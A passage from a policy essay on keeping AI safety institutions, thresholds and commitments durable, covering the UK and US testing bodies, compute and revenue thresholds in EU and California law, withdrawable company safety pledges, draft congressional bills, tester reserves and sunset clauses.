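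An institution is most likely to last through a long wait if people regularly need its work. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology began in 1901 with weights and measures, and industry has needed reliable measurements ever since. An AI testing body could make itself similarly useful by checking the systems that hospitals and banks buy. To keep this routine work from using up all its resources, its charter could reserve a fifth of its budget for work on dangers that have not yet appeared.

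### How secure the present AI bodies are

| Body | Legal basis | Latest funding | Current work |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute | Part of a government department; no statute of its own | About £66 million a year, with another £120 million announced in October 2026 | Tests the most powerful models before release |
| US centre for AI standards | Created by the executive branch; no authorisation from Congress | $10 million in fiscal 2026 | Evaluates models and develops voluntary standards |
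| International AI Safety Report | Agreement at the 2023 AI Safety Summit; no treaty | Relies on the UK institute for its secretariat | Summarises evidence on AI's abilities, risks and safeguards |

The British institute is the world's best-funded agency for testing advanced models, according to Mint's *AI oversight*. Its new funding is part of a package of more than £415 million for AI security, which also covers biological and computer security (techUK's *Budget Bytes* (2026)). A future government could still merge or close the institute without asking Parliament to repeal a law. The institute also depends on companies being willing to give it access to their models.

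Its American counterpart is much weaker. The Commerce Department dropped "safety" from the center's name in June 2025, and it is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. In June 2026 the administration reportedly told the center to stop publishing reports on leading models' abilities (Hsiao, 2026, *Trump administration reportedly halts public AI capability reports amid national security push*). In November it had no permanent director (La Nación, *Staff at the US center for AI safety*), and its officials were informally reporting to a White House office (PBS News, 2026, *AP sources*). Some people think this closeness to the White House could bring the center more money, but it also makes it easier for politicians to suppress findings they dislike.

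Several members of Congress want to establish the centre permanently in law. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, says it is unhealthy for every administration to create a new agency (MeriTalk's *Obernolte Plans to Introduce Bill to Permanently Establish CAISI*). The House science committee unanimously approved his bill, which would provide $20 million a year, though he thinks the centre needs closer to $100 million (FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*). A broader draft, the Great American AI Act, would authorise the larger sum for 2027 to 2029 (FedScoop's *Bipartisan 'Great American AI Act' draft proposes new federal AI governance framework*). In late November Republicans still hoped to pass the broader measure before the new Congress met on 3 January, according to Vedomosti's *Республиканцы в США пытаются закрепить слабое регулирование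 ИИ* (2026).

Authorising money only permits Congress to spend it, so a later Congress could keep the statute and give the centre nothing, as happened with OTA. A law would do more good if it also required the centre to publish its test results, except for dangerous details, because officials would then have to break the law to silence it.

The International AI Safety Report, which Yoshua Bengio chairs, published full editions in January 2025 and February 2026, with shorter updates in between. About 30 countries nominate advisers. The report has continued even though the summit series that commissioned it dropped "safety" from its name in 2025, when JD Vance told the Paris meeting that he was not there to talk about AI safety. The British institute provides the secretariat, so a budget cut in London could damage both the institute and the report. Sharing the secretariat between two or three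 countries would make the report harder to end, just as having many members has made the climate panel's reports harder to end.

### Thresholds that stop fitting

The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. California's SB 53 sets its threshold at 10²⁶ and puts its strictest duties on developers that also had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. Illinois's SB 315 also uses revenue. These thresholds are easy to check and spare small companies the paperwork, but they only roughly indicate danger.

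Better algorithms can make a compute threshold obsolete even if nobody changes the law. Suppose they divide the compute needed for a given ability by *f* each year. After *n* years, a model that once took *C* operations to train takes

*C* ÷ *f*ⁿ

Suppose a dangerous model takes 10²⁷ operations to train today, and the compute needed to match it falls by a factor of three each year. Developers could then build an equally dangerous model below California's threshold of 10²⁶ operations in just over two years, and below Europe's threshold of 10²⁵ in just over four. If progress slowed and the yearly factor fell to 1.5, it would take nearly six years to get below California's threshold and just over eleven to get below Europe's. A new paradigm that needed far less compute could bring dangerous models below both thresholds at once.

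Revenue thresholds have a different weakness. After an investment bust, a developer's revenue might fall from $2 billion to $400 million. California's strictest duties would stop applying to it the following year, even though its models might still be widely used and it might have just laid off its safety team. A well-funded start-up such as AMI Labs could also train a dangerous model before it sold anything.

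Review clauses could correct both problems. The European Commission can change the compute threshold without new legislation, unless Parliament or national governments object. It can also designate a model below the threshold on other grounds, such as its test results or number of users. California's Department of Technology must recommend any changes to SB 53's definitions every year from January 2027, but these take effect only if the legislature passes them. The European method is more likely to work in a decade when lawmakers have little interest in AI.

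A good clause would also say what should trigger an early review, such as a model below the threshold that matches the dangerous abilities of models above it. A law with a revenue threshold could keep a developer's duties in force until the developer withdraws its last covered model, however little it earns.

### Promises that companies can withdraw

In 2023 Anthropic promised to pause developing more powerful models if its safety measures were not ready for them. In February 2026 it rewrote the policy and dropped that pledge. It would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (February 2026). This makes some sense, since a careful company that stops alone may let a less careful one overtake it. But a pledge that depends on having a lead is weakest in a close race, when a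 pause might be most valuable.

SB 53 was already in force when Anthropic changed its policy. The law requires large developers to follow their published safety plans, but it lets them weaken a plan if they publish the new version and explain the change within 30 days. This makes weakened commitments more visible but doesn't prevent them. If the law itself set the conditions for a pause, those conditions would also bind competitors, and a company could not drop them to save money in a downturn.

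The White House accord of September 2026 calls for companies to maintain internal monitoring teams, commission outside assessments and set up independent board committees (Indian Defense News' *Trump Declares AI 'Super Intelligence' in Official US Rebrand* (2026)). Companies could adopt these measures faster than Congress could legislate. But the accord is voluntary, and a firm close to bankruptcy would have reason to stop paying its assessors.

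Even a mandatory rule can become a formality if the government neglects it. The American AI Security Act, which two House members introduced in November, would make developers submit powerful models to the National Security Agency for 30 days before release, extendable by another 30. If the government missed its deadline, the developer could release the model anyway (MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*). That protects companies from endless delay, but an agency that had lost most of its AI testers during a long stall would end up letting developers release models it hadn't tested.

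### Keeping proposals and people ready

In *Doing AI safety policy when governments aren't interested*, Whittlestone recommends drafting rules that governments would reject today, so that the rules are ready after an accident or a change of government. For the meantime, she suggests policies that also serve other goals, such as preparing for cyberattacks on essential services. She warns advocates not to disguise safety policies. This would matter even more in a long wait, because officials who discovered the disguise could distrust the advocates for years.

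The most ambitious proposal of this kind is an "Off Switch" for AI, which Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, define as the technical, legal and institutional means to halt dangerous AI development on demand. They want governments to build it before agreeing whether to use it. Much of their plan relies on controlling specialised chips. They note that advanced training now needs many thousands of chips, but that this could change. An Off Switch built for today's data centres might therefore need rebuilding if the way AI is developed changes.

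Congress already has many draft AI bills. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) describes proposals ranging from mandatory kill switches to a ban on superintelligence. But any bill that has not passed by 3 January lapses, and its supporters must reintroduce it. The drafts also need to stay current, so an organisation could ask one lawyer and one engineer to revise each model bill every year, keeping the technical definitions in a separate schedule that is easy to replace.

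The choice of committee matters for the same reason. Some Democrats want a select committee on AI, but incoming chairs of existing committees are lobbying against it to protect their own authority (Lau and colleagues). Their motives may be selfish, but a standing committee would last longer, because the House has to re-create select committees every two years. The White House's new Super Intelligence Force has a charter of only 120 days (TechRadar's *'Yes, we will make that change'*).

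Staff are harder to keep in reserve than draft laws. If a team of 20 testers loses a quarter of its members each year and hires nobody, about five will remain after five years. Keeping the team at 20 means recruiting and training five people a year, even when there seems to be little for them to do. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, wants the American centre to recruit experts for "tours of duty". Governments could keep in touch with these experts afterwards and bring them back for two weeks of training a year, as armies do with reservists.

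Regular exercises would help too. At planetary defence conferences, astronomers practise responding to an imaginary asteroid whose chance of impact changes as new observations arrive. AI agencies could rehearse a break-in by AI agents in the same way, with companies, police and power operators. Participants would find out whether their contact numbers still worked, and new staff would learn from people who had handled the incidents of 2026.

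### When a lasting rule is wrong

Whatever makes a good rule hard to repeal can also protect a bad one. In 1958 Congress passed the Delaney Clause, which banned any food additive found to cause cancer in people or animals, however small the dose. Chemists later learned to detect much smaller traces, so the rule threatened pesticides whose risk regulators considered negligible. Congress did not exempt pesticide residues until 1996. A fixed compute threshold could cause a similar problem if cheaper chips let hospitals and small firms train harmless models above it.

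A sunset clause ends a rule on a set date unless lawmakers renew it. A bipartisan House draft would override some state AI laws for three years, after which states could enforce their own rules again unless Congress acted (Kelley, 2026, *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years*). That limits the damage if the override turns out to be a mistake. But in a long wait, many useful rules with sunset clauses would expire because nobody was paying attention. A rule with a three-year limit needs four renewals to last fifteen years, and if each has an 80 per cent chance of passing, the rule has only a 41 per cent chance of surviving.

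Reporting duties and whistleblower protections impose a small enough burden to remain in force unless lawmakers repeal them, with regular reviews to correct the details. There is a stronger case for putting an expiry date on burdensome restrictions. It is harder to decide whether a ban on superintelligence should expire. Under the moratorium Ord prefers, those who want to lift it must justify doing so, which makes sense if resuming too early might do irreversible harm. Someone who thinks that danger is remote would instead require those who want to renew the ban to justify renewing it.
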